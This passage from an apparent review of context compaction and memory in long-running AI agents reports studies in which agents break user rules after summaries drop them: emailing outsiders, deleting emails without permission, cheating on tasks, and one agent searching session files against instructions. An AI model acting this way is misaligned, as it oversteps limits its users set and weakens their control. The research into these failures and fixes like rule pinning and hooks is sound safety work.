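Repeated rewriting can also destroy almost everything at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "context collapse" and describes a case in which a model kept notes on how to complete tasks in simulated apps and rewrote all of them at every step. At step 60, the notes came to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. This was a single case study, and the notes held general lessons rather than a record of one project, but nothing in the ordinary compaction procedure would prevent the same thing from happening to a project summary.

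Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewrites with small changes to a list. Each entry has its own identifier. The model proposes new or revised entries and ordinary code merges them, so all other entries stay exactly as they were. Their full system beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks, although other parts of the system contributed to that result.

To stop the list growing without limit, the code also removes entries that mean nearly the same thing. That makes sense for general lessons but could be risky for files. The entries for `buoys_fixed2.csv` and the table that replaced it in week nine would probably look very similar, and the agent needs to know which is which.

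### Proposed repairs

*Slipstream* tests a summary before the agent relies on it. While the model writes the summary, the agent carries on with the full history, usually for two to four steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary includes the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system corrects the summary before switching to it.

This method raised accuracy over ordinary compaction by 1.3 to 8.8 points in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and compaction threshold. Running the agent and the summariser in parallel without the judge saved time but left accuracy about the same. However, both models were small, and the harness compacted very early, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in the coding tests.

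The check also covers only the next few steps. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of errors in the coding tests first appeared within three steps, but those tasks were short. The reservoir agent's day 19 summary would have passed, because the agent did not need the missing path until day 60.

A simpler fix is to hide old tool outputs instead of summarising them, which is called tool-result clearing or observation masking. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared the two methods in software engineering agents. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of the problems with old outputs hidden and 53.8% with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with summaries, solving 36.0% against 35.6%, but hiding outputs was consistently the cheapest method.

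Fan and colleagues confirmed this in 2026 with four open-weight models. The table shows what share of SWE-bench Verified problems the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved.

| Window | No compaction | Old outputs hidden | Older history summarised | Outputs hidden first, then summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 6.4% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 59.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

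With the smaller window, managing the history at all mattered far more than which method was used. Most runs fitted in the larger window without it. Hiding outputs first and summarising only when necessary was the cheapest approach on average at every window size. The models hardly ever used the tool it provided for retrieving hidden outputs.

In a long project, hiding outputs keeps the call that saved `buoys_fixed2.csv`, including its path, in the conversation, whereas a summary may omit it. Solve rates don't measure this advantage. But the calls also accumulate, so a session that ran for months would still eventually have to summarise or delete them.

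Structured eviction chooses what to delete by the kind of work it came from. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system in which the agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action as it goes, and records which explorations each action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed procedure deletes material without using a model. It starts with the oldest completed actions, and deletes an exploration only after every action that relied on it has been deleted. It never deletes the user's messages.

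One session that repeatedly deleted parts of its context completed 89 tasks in a row, using 80 million tokens in total, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. This suggests that the agent could do each task without the earlier ones. If so, the experiment shows that a very long session did no harm, but not that the agent could still find something from its first week. The method deletes actions first because their results are already on disk. This rule is dangerous for a project whose only index is the conversation, because the record of saving a corrected table, for example, is an action. Frequent deletions also repeatedly break the prompt cache, which Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge can cost more than ordinary compaction.

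*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summary unchanged and adds up to 4,096 "memory tokens", which a separate network produces from the old history and the summary. Each token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the main model's input but doesn't correspond to any word. Training adjusts the network until the main model, given the summary and these tokens, predicts nearly the same continuation as it would from the full history.

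This raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on a set of business workflows from 35.5% to 45.3%. On web research and command-line tasks, two models gained 3.0 to 4.5 points and got identical results from the same tool 18–30% less often, though each comparison rests on a single run. The gain doesn't seem to come from length alone. In a separate test on finding and citing information in documents, a longer written summary scored the same as the short one (39.8), while the memory tokens raised the score to 43.4, the same as the full text.

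The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through its provider's ordinary interface cannot add it. People also cannot read the memory tokens, so if the tokens led the agent to the wrong table of buoy readings, the engineer would have no entry to look up and correct.

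## What happens to standing rules when the history is compacted?

A standing rule limits how an agent may work for the rest of a project. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), the most detailed study of how compaction affects such rules, gives the example of an office assistant whose user tells it early on never to email anyone outside the company. When the user later asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses and forwards the draft to someone inside instead. After a lot of other work, the harness compacts the conversation. The summary covers the contract and the open tasks but leaves out the rule, and the assistant emails the lawyer the next time the user asks.

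A summary is supposed to contain what the agent needs to continue its current task, and a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, isn't part of any task. If the summary omits the rule, nothing later reminds the agent of it. An agent that has lost a file path may notice when it hits an error, or find the path by listing the folder, but an email to an outsider goes through whether or not the agent knows of the ban. Salle and colleagues also point out that an agent can continue without the rule, though perhaps not correctly.

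### Chen's experiment

Chen wrote nine single-session tasks. Each began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work and ended with a request that would break the rule. Five of the rules were local policies, such as the ban on outside email, a $100 spending limit and a requirement to write only in English. The other four were norms that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting production data.

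The last request included everything the agent needed, and the agent had to respond with one tool call. A program checked that call for the forbidden effect, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Each of seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. The table shows how often the models broke the rule.

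| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen attributes this to the summary, which presents the forbidden request as ordinary unfinished work. But each single-model figure comes from 27 episodes, so the gap is only six episodes for DeepSeek and three for Kimi.

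Chen also had a separate model judge whether each of 405 compacted histories, from five of the models, still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 histories that had kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 that had lost it. Two-thirds of the histories come from tests of whether an outsider can exploit this weakness, and Chen found that an outsider can.

### Is the missing rule the cause?

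Agents might also break rules simply because the conversation has become long. Chen tested this by giving GLM-5.1 an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, and it broke no rules. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to 0%, so omitting the rule was enough to cause them. But 5,900 tokens is short, so the test doesn't exclude an effect of length. Gamage found that prohibitions weakened in some models' longer conversations.

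Chen then had three models write summaries for one another, using the five local policies and 15 episodes per combination.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's perfect score in the main experiment seems to come from its summaries, because it broke the rules in about half of the episodes when another model wrote the summaries. Averaged over the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is a little too strong. Still, a developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries may also change how well the agent follows its rules.

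Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Real summaries are usually much longer than 300 words, but they also have much more history to cover. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Which rules disappear?

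Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the local policies but only 6 for the general norms. The largest increases were for the English-only rule (67 points) and the ban on outside email (62). Violations did not increase for the rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or turning off audit logs. Models have learned in training to refuse such requests, so they can follow these rules without seeing them written down. Training doesn't teach them a project's own rules, such as "never overwrite the raw buoy readings", so they need the written text to follow those.

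Salle and colleagues found a similar divide in 44 real coding sessions. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries preserved 81%, far more than most of the artificial tests would suggest. They lost only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from its files, but it can't recover an instruction to leave a folder alone that way.

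### Replications

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a similar failure with an email inbox. They based the test on a reported incident in February 2026, in which the assistant OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta who had told it to confirm before acting. In the test, the user asks for suggestions about what to delete and adds "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction at 100,000 tokens, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30.

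The rule survived in only 25 of the summaries. Deletions occurred in 30 sessions, and 28 of those had lost the rule. That is 37% of all the sessions that lost it, close to Chen's 38%. When the user's next message restated the rule, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam emails.

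In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens or more, and on average only 17% survived compaction. Some of this loss is artificial, because each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat an early rule as no longer in force. But retention was also low in research histories that each came from a single session. The summarisers also kept at most 28.6% of 126 instructions that were already present in real coding tasks.

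Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive compaction, though none of the following measures made survival reliable. Rules usually survived more often when they came late in the conversation or when the user repeated them. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% with one of the better summarisers.

Asking the summariser to keep rules isn't reliable either. On the program-rebuilding tasks described in the previous section, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating and used a summary prompt that asked the summariser to include lasting constraints. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, though, so this experiment doesn't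 show that losing the rules made them cheat.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, report an even steeper decline. They compacted 20 sets of agent instructions from public code repositories with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling it to keep every safety rule word for word. It kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. Each round halved the text, though, so the last version was only about 3% as long as the original. Such instructions are also often stored in files that a harness can reload after compaction.

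### Where the rule is kept

Chen delivered the same rule through four channels and compacted the history each time, using three models and the five local policies.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| Instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message, which holds the standing instructions, was safe because the harness never summarised it. Other text can be just as safe if the harness treats it the same way. When Chen used a method that kept the oldest and newest messages, violations stayed at 0% because the rule was in one of the oldest. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages, the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs.

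Products therefore differ in which rules they protect. seratch (2025), a developer who proposed adding support for OpenAI's compaction service to an agent toolkit, explains that the service compresses everything except the user's messages. The sample response in OpenAI's *Compact conversation* likewise includes a user message as plain text. So a ban the user typed should survive, but one the agent read in a policy document may not. Nobody can check, because OpenAI compresses the rest into a form people can't read.

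Claude Code reloads most of its start-up material after compaction, including the `CLAUDE.md` file in the project's main folder. But rules for particular files enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction later summarises them along with everything else. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must last into the main `CLAUDE.md` file or remove the rule's restriction to particular files.

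Anthropic has also added a form of compaction that applications can trigger on demand. According to its *Compaction overview*, developers can keep recent turns word for word and write their own summary prompt. Keeping recent turns won't preserve a rule from the first week. A custom prompt may help, but when Wang and colleagues wrote one to preserve rules, fewer than 40% survived in the chat histories.

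### Copying rules past every compaction

Pinning is safer because it doesn't rely on the summariser to preserve the rules. The harness stores the exact wording of each rule separately, inserts it after every compaction and checks that it is there. Chen's pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, and violations returned to 0% for all seven models. They stayed at 0% when the harness also pinned 15 irrelevant rules, although rules accumulated over months could be harder to manage.

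Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. With the rule pinned, they completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague or buying something within the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place in an uncompacted history.

*Ghost in the Context* (2026) reports weaker results for pinning with three small open-weight models. Pinning helped a little compared with cutting off old text, but most of that benefit disappeared when it was compared with well-structured compaction. Exact compliance was low throughout, and pinning does little for a model that often breaks rules it can see.

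Pinning also requires an explicitly stated rule that the harness can copy. Suppose the engineer has complained twice about changes to the raw buoy readings but has never forbidden them. The agent might infer a rule from the complaints, but the harness has no statement of that rule to copy.

Even with a separate list for standing rules, a person or a program has to recognise each rule as one. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rules to such a list. The list captured more than 90% of them, and adding it to the summary raised accuracy on two-option questions from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But the model read only user messages, so it would miss a policy in a document. It also never removed rules from the list, so one that the user later withdrew might stay there.

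Some rules look like ordinary facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked models to identify them. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every direct command but only 62% of plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". It recognised 90% when asked instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. In the reservoir project, "one thermometer has been drifting upwards" is a fact about the data, but it also means nobody should use the uncorrected readings.

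Summaries can also contain false rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined summaries by two small open-weight models. Between 1.2% and 2.4% included a restriction that the record didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% included an unsupported approval. In one case, a colleague had approved a name change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary described it as still valid. The next agent made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text.

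Chu planted a false approval, and adding a correct statement of the permissions after the summary only partly overrode it. Pinning has the same weakness, since it adds the true rule without removing a false one. More precise instructions helped prevent false restrictions. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system message with one explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

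When a rule must never be broken, the harness can block the action itself. Anthropic warns that Claude treats `CLAUDE.md` as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends a hook for any action that must be blocked whatever the model decides. A hook is a check the harness runs before a tool call. It could reject an email to an outside address or a command that writes to `data/raw`, but it couldn't easily enforce a rule such as "ask me before you change the forecasting method".

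## Can an agent keep the full transcript and search it?

Text takes up little disk space, so a harness can summarise the conversation as usual and also save every message and tool result in a plain log for the agent to search when needed. In tests, this recovers exact details from long histories almost perfectly. It will probably help less with a project's forgotten files, because the agent has to suspect that a file exists before it looks for it.

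### How GrepMem works

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, call their version GrepMem, after `grep`, a standard command that finds the lines of a text that match a pattern. It works like this:

1. The harness starts both the context and the log with the standing instructions and the task. The search tool is off, since the agent can still see everything.
2. The model replies, usually with a tool call. The harness runs the call and adds the reply and the result to both the context and the log.
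3. When the context nears its limit, the harness compacts it as usual and saves the summary to the log as well.
4. The harness turns on the search tool, `grep_history`, and adds a line telling the agent that it can search the full history.
5. The agent carries on and decides for itself when to search. Later compactions replace the context again but leave the log alone.

Each record in the log has a header that gives the turn and the tool it came from. A search returns either the matching lines with their neighbours, oldest first and ten at a time by default, or only a count of the matches. Each response stops at 6,000 characters, so a broad search can't fill the context window.

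In the paper's example, an agent researching a Georgian composer searches for `doc_8812|born in 19\d\d`, which matches either a document's identifier or the words "born in" followed by a year in the 1900s. The search finds four lines.

| Where the line is | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Turn 3, a list of search results | The identifier |
| Turn 4, the document itself | The identifier |
| Turn 4, the document itself | The composer's birth in Tbilisi in 1931 |
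| The first summary | A note that the document describes a candidate whose birth year still needs checking |

The search recovers the birth year, which the summary left out. The last match is the agent's own summary, because the log keeps summaries too.

### The evaluation

Yang, Shi and Zhao trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, separately under five memory strategies, with the same training data and a 32,768-token window each time. The strategy that kept everything and stopped when the window was full did worst on every test. The table gives the accuracy of the other four after training. The third of these is modelled on MemGPT, an earlier system that combines summaries with editable notes and a searchable message history.

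| Test | Summaries | Old outputs hidden | MemGPT-style | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values from a long stream | 13.9% | 20.7% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Entries in a long service log | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Three research questions at once | 38.1% | 34.8% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| Another agent's run, read in pieces | 45.2% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Another agent's run, kept as a searchable file | 45.5% | 44.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |

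The first two tests come from ContextBench, a benchmark designed to test memory separately from reasoning and knowledge (Shao, Shen and colleagues, *Context Language Models*, 2026). The agent reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and then answers 24 questions, for example by giving the value stored under a certain key or counting the log entries that meet a condition. No summary could hold thousands of arbitrary values, so the two lossy methods had little chance of doing well. Yang, Shi and Zhao don't report two other ContextBench tasks, which require the agent to keep important items word for word and to update a Sudoku board as moves arrive.

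The MemGPT-style agent did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values, which suggests that keeping the original text searchable matters more than the details of the tool. The agent's search counts whole messages rather than lines, which may explain why it did worse on the service log. It also used more than three times as many tokens as GrepMem on these two tests.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over the summariser on the research questions is less secure. Before training, the summariser scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. Training then raised GrepMem's score by 6 points and lowered the summariser's by 7, so the trained GrepMem beat the untrained summariser by only 1.7 points. The summariser scored 42.9% at the checkpoint just before the reported one, so part of its fall is probably noise.

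The last two tests, from AMA-Bench, use questions about recorded runs of other agents. When the agent read a run in pieces, GrepMem searched its log about 19 times per run and used 2.3 times as many tokens as summarising. It scored 0.9 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of these questions are about why something happened or how a situation changed, and a summary can preserve that information. Searching increased token use much less elsewhere, by 6% on the research questions and 19% on ContextBench.

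These results are for one small model working in a single session. The longest stream was only about a seventh as long as the reservoir project's 6.5 million tokens.

### Text search or vector search?

An agent can also search a log by meaning, using vector search. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can find a passage that shares no words with the query, but the system has to convert every passage in advance.

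In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. When the search results went straight into the context, grep did better in all ten. The narrowest margin was 76.7% against 75.0%, and the widest was 86.2% against 62.9%. When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search did better in five of the ten. With the same chats and search method, GPT-5.4's grep score in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

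The paper's second experiment casts doubt on grep's advantage. It varied the number of irrelevant sessions around the answer, and its longest setting used complete histories, as the first experiment had. In that setting, vector search did better than grep in five of nine combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment. Sen and colleagues' own harness also gave the agent 15 vector search results before it began, apparently even when the agent could use only grep.

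*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReFind, which searches past messages with BM25, a keyword method that ranks messages by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The agent can search up to four times. Each search returns the messages around every match, can be limited to certain dates, and skips sessions the agent has already seen. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, ReFind averaged 58.2% over six tests with about 2,800 questions, compared with 53.2% for the best system that organised the history in advance.

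Replacing ReFind's keyword search with vector search lowered its score from 93.2% to 91.3% on one set of 50 questions and from 89.3% to 82.2% on another of 15, a difference of about one question in each set. Limiting ReFind to one search lowered the scores by 8.5 and 20.4 points. So being able to look at the results and search again seems to matter more than whether the search uses keywords or vectors.

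### A search needs a cue

In nearly all of these tests, the agent can tell from the question what to look for. For instance, a ContextBench question about a stored value includes the key. GrepMem's tool description recommends searching for exact strings the agent has already seen, such as names, dates and identifiers. An agent that starts a new session on day 60 of the reservoir project hasn't seen any such strings.

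Suppose that on day 70 the engineer asks the agent to convert the project's timestamps from local time to UTC. The agent converts the table of readings, checks it and reports that the work is done. That night, the job on the rented server adds new readings in local time, and from then on the table mixes the two. Searching the transcript for "nightly job" would have returned the server's address and the path of the script. But the request doesn't mention a job and nothing on the project's own disk looks wrong, so the agent would have to think to ask what else writes to the table.

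In another case, the agent does search, but for the wrong words. In week five it tested its first forecasting model on years with warm winters, saved the results as `v1_mild_jan.csv` and wrote "dropping v1, it breaks when January is mild". On day 80, the engineer asks whether the project has ever tested a model on warm winters. The agent searches for "warm winter" and gets no matches. It tries "winter" and gets forty lines about ice on the buoys. It answers no and runs the test again. As Sen and colleagues put it, grep "punishes vocabulary mismatch", and an empty result looks the same whether the agent searched for the wrong words or the test was never run. Vector search would probably have found the message, because "mild January" and "warm winter" mean nearly the same. It wouldn't have helped in the timestamp case, because a request about time zones isn't similar in meaning to a message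 about setting up a server.

The best evidence comes from research on personal assistants. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) has 125 tasks in which a fact about the user should change the answer to a later question that doesn't mention it. For example, a user who has a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, and many lilies are poisonous to cats. The fact appears once in a long chat history, followed by 38 other sessions. The researchers ask for the fact directly and, separately, ask the question that depends on it.

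| How GPT-5-mini could get the fact | Correct when asked for the fact | Correct when the question only depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of the raw chats | 53.6% | 9.6% |
| Vector search of the raw chats | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| Six memory systems, best result | 100% | 14.4% |
| A profile of up to 200 lines, always in context | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| The fact itself in context | – | 84.0% |

The model usually used the fact correctly when it was in the context, but the search rarely returned it. Some of the correct answers in the last column didn't depend on finding the fact. One version of vector search returned it in 0.8% of the tasks, yet the model answered 9.6% of the tasks correctly.

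Searching more didn't help either. An agent allowed up to fifteen steps per question scored 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on the vector model. Li, Du and colleagues explain that even a good question such as "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" doesn't resemble anything in the store. The query "does the user keep a cat?" works, but an agent would have to guess it from everything that lilies might harm.

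These figures overstate how often search fails in ordinary use, because the researchers removed 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks for having an obvious match between fact and question. The tested facts are also about people rather than files. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests a similar gap with goals and preferences that a speaker only implied. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a project's artifacts, but the timestamp example has the same structure as the cat example.

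### Getting the agent to look

Agents often don't use a search tool even when it would help. The coding models mentioned earlier rarely retrieved the tool outputs that their harness had hidden. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. In one run, the agent had a memory store with four relevant notes, working tools and instructions to use them. It finished the task in 114 turns without opening the store.

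In another of Saha's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten made-up facts at the start of a long file audit, and the harness then deleted the file that contained them. The facts were missing from 106 of the next 108 summaries. At the end, the agent had to put the ten facts in its report. It had no memory tool and had been told not to use the command line, but it searched the harness's session files anyway and recovered all ten. So an agent can search old transcripts very persistently when it knows what is missing. Each of these results comes from a single run, and Saha develops a memory tool that inserts notes automatically.

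A standing instruction can make the agent check its past sessions on every prompt. In Microsoft's *I Wasted 68 Minutes a Day Re-Explaining My Code* (2026), Desi Villanueva, a sales engineer at the company, describes auto-memory, a tool for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI. Copilot already saved every session in a database on Villanueva's computer but didn't read it. Auto-memory lets the agent query that database, and a line in the project's instruction file has it run the tool first on every prompt. The agent starts by listing the ten files it touched most recently and the last five sessions, which takes about 50 tokens. If that isn't enough, it searches for a term or opens a whole session.

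Villanueva's database held 399 sessions. In the post's example, the user asks for a fix to a failing test without saying which one. Without the tool, the agent spends 8 minutes looking around, uses about 16,000 tokens, and still isn't sure which test the user means. With it, the agent finds the right test in 30 seconds using 1,100 tokens. The 68 minutes in the title are Villanueva's own estimate of the time lost each day to re-explaining work, and the post doesn't include an estimate of the time lost once the tool was in use.

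The first step needs no search term because it lists recent work. This suits someone who returns to yesterday's problem. On day 60, though, the ten latest files would not include the table that the reservoir agent saved on day 12, while a manifest of the whole project would.

### Old statements and the agent's own mistakes

Like a long context, a log mixes current and outdated statements, and the newest isn't always the right one. GrepMem lists the oldest matches first, so if 240 lines mention `buoys_final.csv`, the first page shows the ten earliest, written when that table was current. To see newer ones, the agent can count the matches and jump to the last page.

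Two of ReFind's six tests give the agent facts that later statements replace. ReFind scored 62.7% on questions about one such fact and 8.8% on questions that combine several. Both scores were the highest among 16 systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. A current model would probably do better.

The log also contains the agent's own errors. In a second run of Saha's file audit, which had 64 files in sixteen phases, the agent came to believe it was on "Phase 52", covering files 203 to 206. Its summaries carried this belief from one context window to the next, and it searched its transcripts 37 times for a task specification that never existed. A search of that log for "Phase 52" would return many matches, all written by the agent.

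Repetition can make such an error look well supported. If one summary names the wrong table and the next twenty copy it, a search returns 21 matches for the mistake and perhaps one for the command that saved the right table. ReFind's ranking could make this worse, because it favours sessions with many matches. GrepMem labels each match as a tool output or a summary, so an agent can give more weight to the original output. It also excludes earlier search results from new searches, which prevents some repetition.

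Size is a smaller problem, because at about four characters per token, the reservoir project's whole history would take 26 megabytes, which a computer can search very quickly. But the number of matches for any common word keeps growing, and the agent has to read them. The log may also contain sensitive information, so Yang, Shi and Zhao recommend access controls and rules on how long to keep it. A time limit could delete the first weeks of a project while the agent still needs them.

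### Reading the whole log with code

An agent that doesn't know what to search for could read everything. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to do this without loading the whole text into the main model's context. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code that splits the text into pieces and calls a language model on each one. The code stores the answers in other variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints.

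The table compares this with other methods. All the results use GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini reading the pieces for the recursive model.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarising while reading | Coding agent with the text in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0% (too long) | 70.5% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| Label every entry and combine the labels | 131,000 | 44.0% | 46.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
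| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 58.0% |

Once a very long text was in a file, an ordinary coding agent could find a few facts in it as well as the recursive model could. The recursive model did much better only when the task required comparing every entry with every other.

The reservoir agent could use the method to go through all 65 sessions and list the files, services and decisions each one produced. It would need no search term and would find both the nightly job and the test on mild Januaries. The cost would be small, since Zhang, Kraska and Khattab estimate that GPT-5-mini could read 6 to 11 million tokens for $1.50 to $2.75. But the task is most like the one in the second row of the table, where the recursive model made many mistakes and had only a modest lead. Newer models would presumably miss less.

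The pieces can be split further, but this doesn't always help. A third level of calls raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task from 58.0% to 76.0%, while a second level lowered the open-weight Qwen3-Coder's score on the labelling task from 48.0% to 26.0%. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces the method, also found lower accuracy with deeper calls. In some of these calls, the model answered from its general knowledge instead of the text, and in others it kept checking answers it already had.

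Shao and colleagues point out that a recursive model controls what it reads but not its own context, which keeps growing as it works. A long-running agent would therefore still need compaction. The agent would also need a reason to start such a survey, and the resulting list would be out of date as soon as it made another file.

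## What do databases of extracted memories add, and how do they go wrong?

With a memory database, an agent doesn't have to read through months of transcript. After each session, a model extracts short facts and stores them, and the agent later loads the few that seem relevant. In tests, these systems often lose details that later matter or return facts that are no longer true. Most of the tests are about people's lives, so even a good score is little evidence that an agent could list what a project has produced.

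### From conversation to stored fact

The process usually has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads the session and writes short statements, such as "`buoys_fixed2.csv` holds the corrected readings".
2. **Reconcile.** The system looks up similar statements it already has. A model or a rule then decides whether to add the new one, merge it with an old one, delete an old one or do nothing.
3. **Store.** The system saves the result as text, as vectors or as a graph, which links people, files and events by their relations.
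4. **Rank and load.** When a request arrives, the system scores the stored memories against it and puts the best few in the context.

The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b, it is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while vectors at right angles score 0.

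Cosine similarity ignores time. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues about 25 simulated characters in a small town, used it to score relevance and added scores for recency and importance. Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour since the character last used the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a model gives each memory. The system rescales each score so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the three.

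Suppose that on day 80 the engineer asks which file holds the corrected readings, and the store has three memories. The importance and relevance scores here are invented.

| Memory | Last used | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "`buoys_fixed2.csv` holds the corrected readings" | 30 days ago | 0.03 | 8 | 0.90 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| "Second thermometer faulty, new table in `data/v3`" | 19 days ago | 0.10 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.09 + 1 + 0.75 = 1.84 |
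| "Engineer wants blue lines on charts" | 1 day ago | 0.89 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

The outdated table ranks first. If recency fell by 0.5% a day instead of 0.5% an hour, the second memory would score 2.11 and rank first instead, so the ranking depends on a decay rate that nobody chose for this project. Recency is also measured from the last time the agent used a memory, so an outdated memory that it keeps fetching stays recent.

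### From MemGPT to Zep

MemGPT, also from 2023, let the model decide what stayed in its immediate context and what went to outside stores. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) likens this design to an operating system.

Three systems from 2025 store and update memories in different ways. Mem0 extracts single facts and has a model add, update or delete entries. A-MEM writes longer notes, tags them, links them to related notes and reorganises them as more arrive. Zep, built on the open-source engine Graphiti, keeps a graph of facts with dates. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one invalid instead of deleting it.

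Products can stop matching their published designs. Murshed (2026) found in *StaleBench* that version 2.0.11 of Mem0 no longer decides whether to add a new memory or update an existing one when it takes in a fact.

In a survey of 218 papers up to the end of 2025, Huang and colleagues sort external memory into vector indices, text records and structured stores. Plain text is common in current products. Zep's *Markdown is not agent memory* argues for structured memory but acknowledges that Claude Code, the agent Manus and Letta's newer system, MemFS, all use files.

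### What the extractor leaves out

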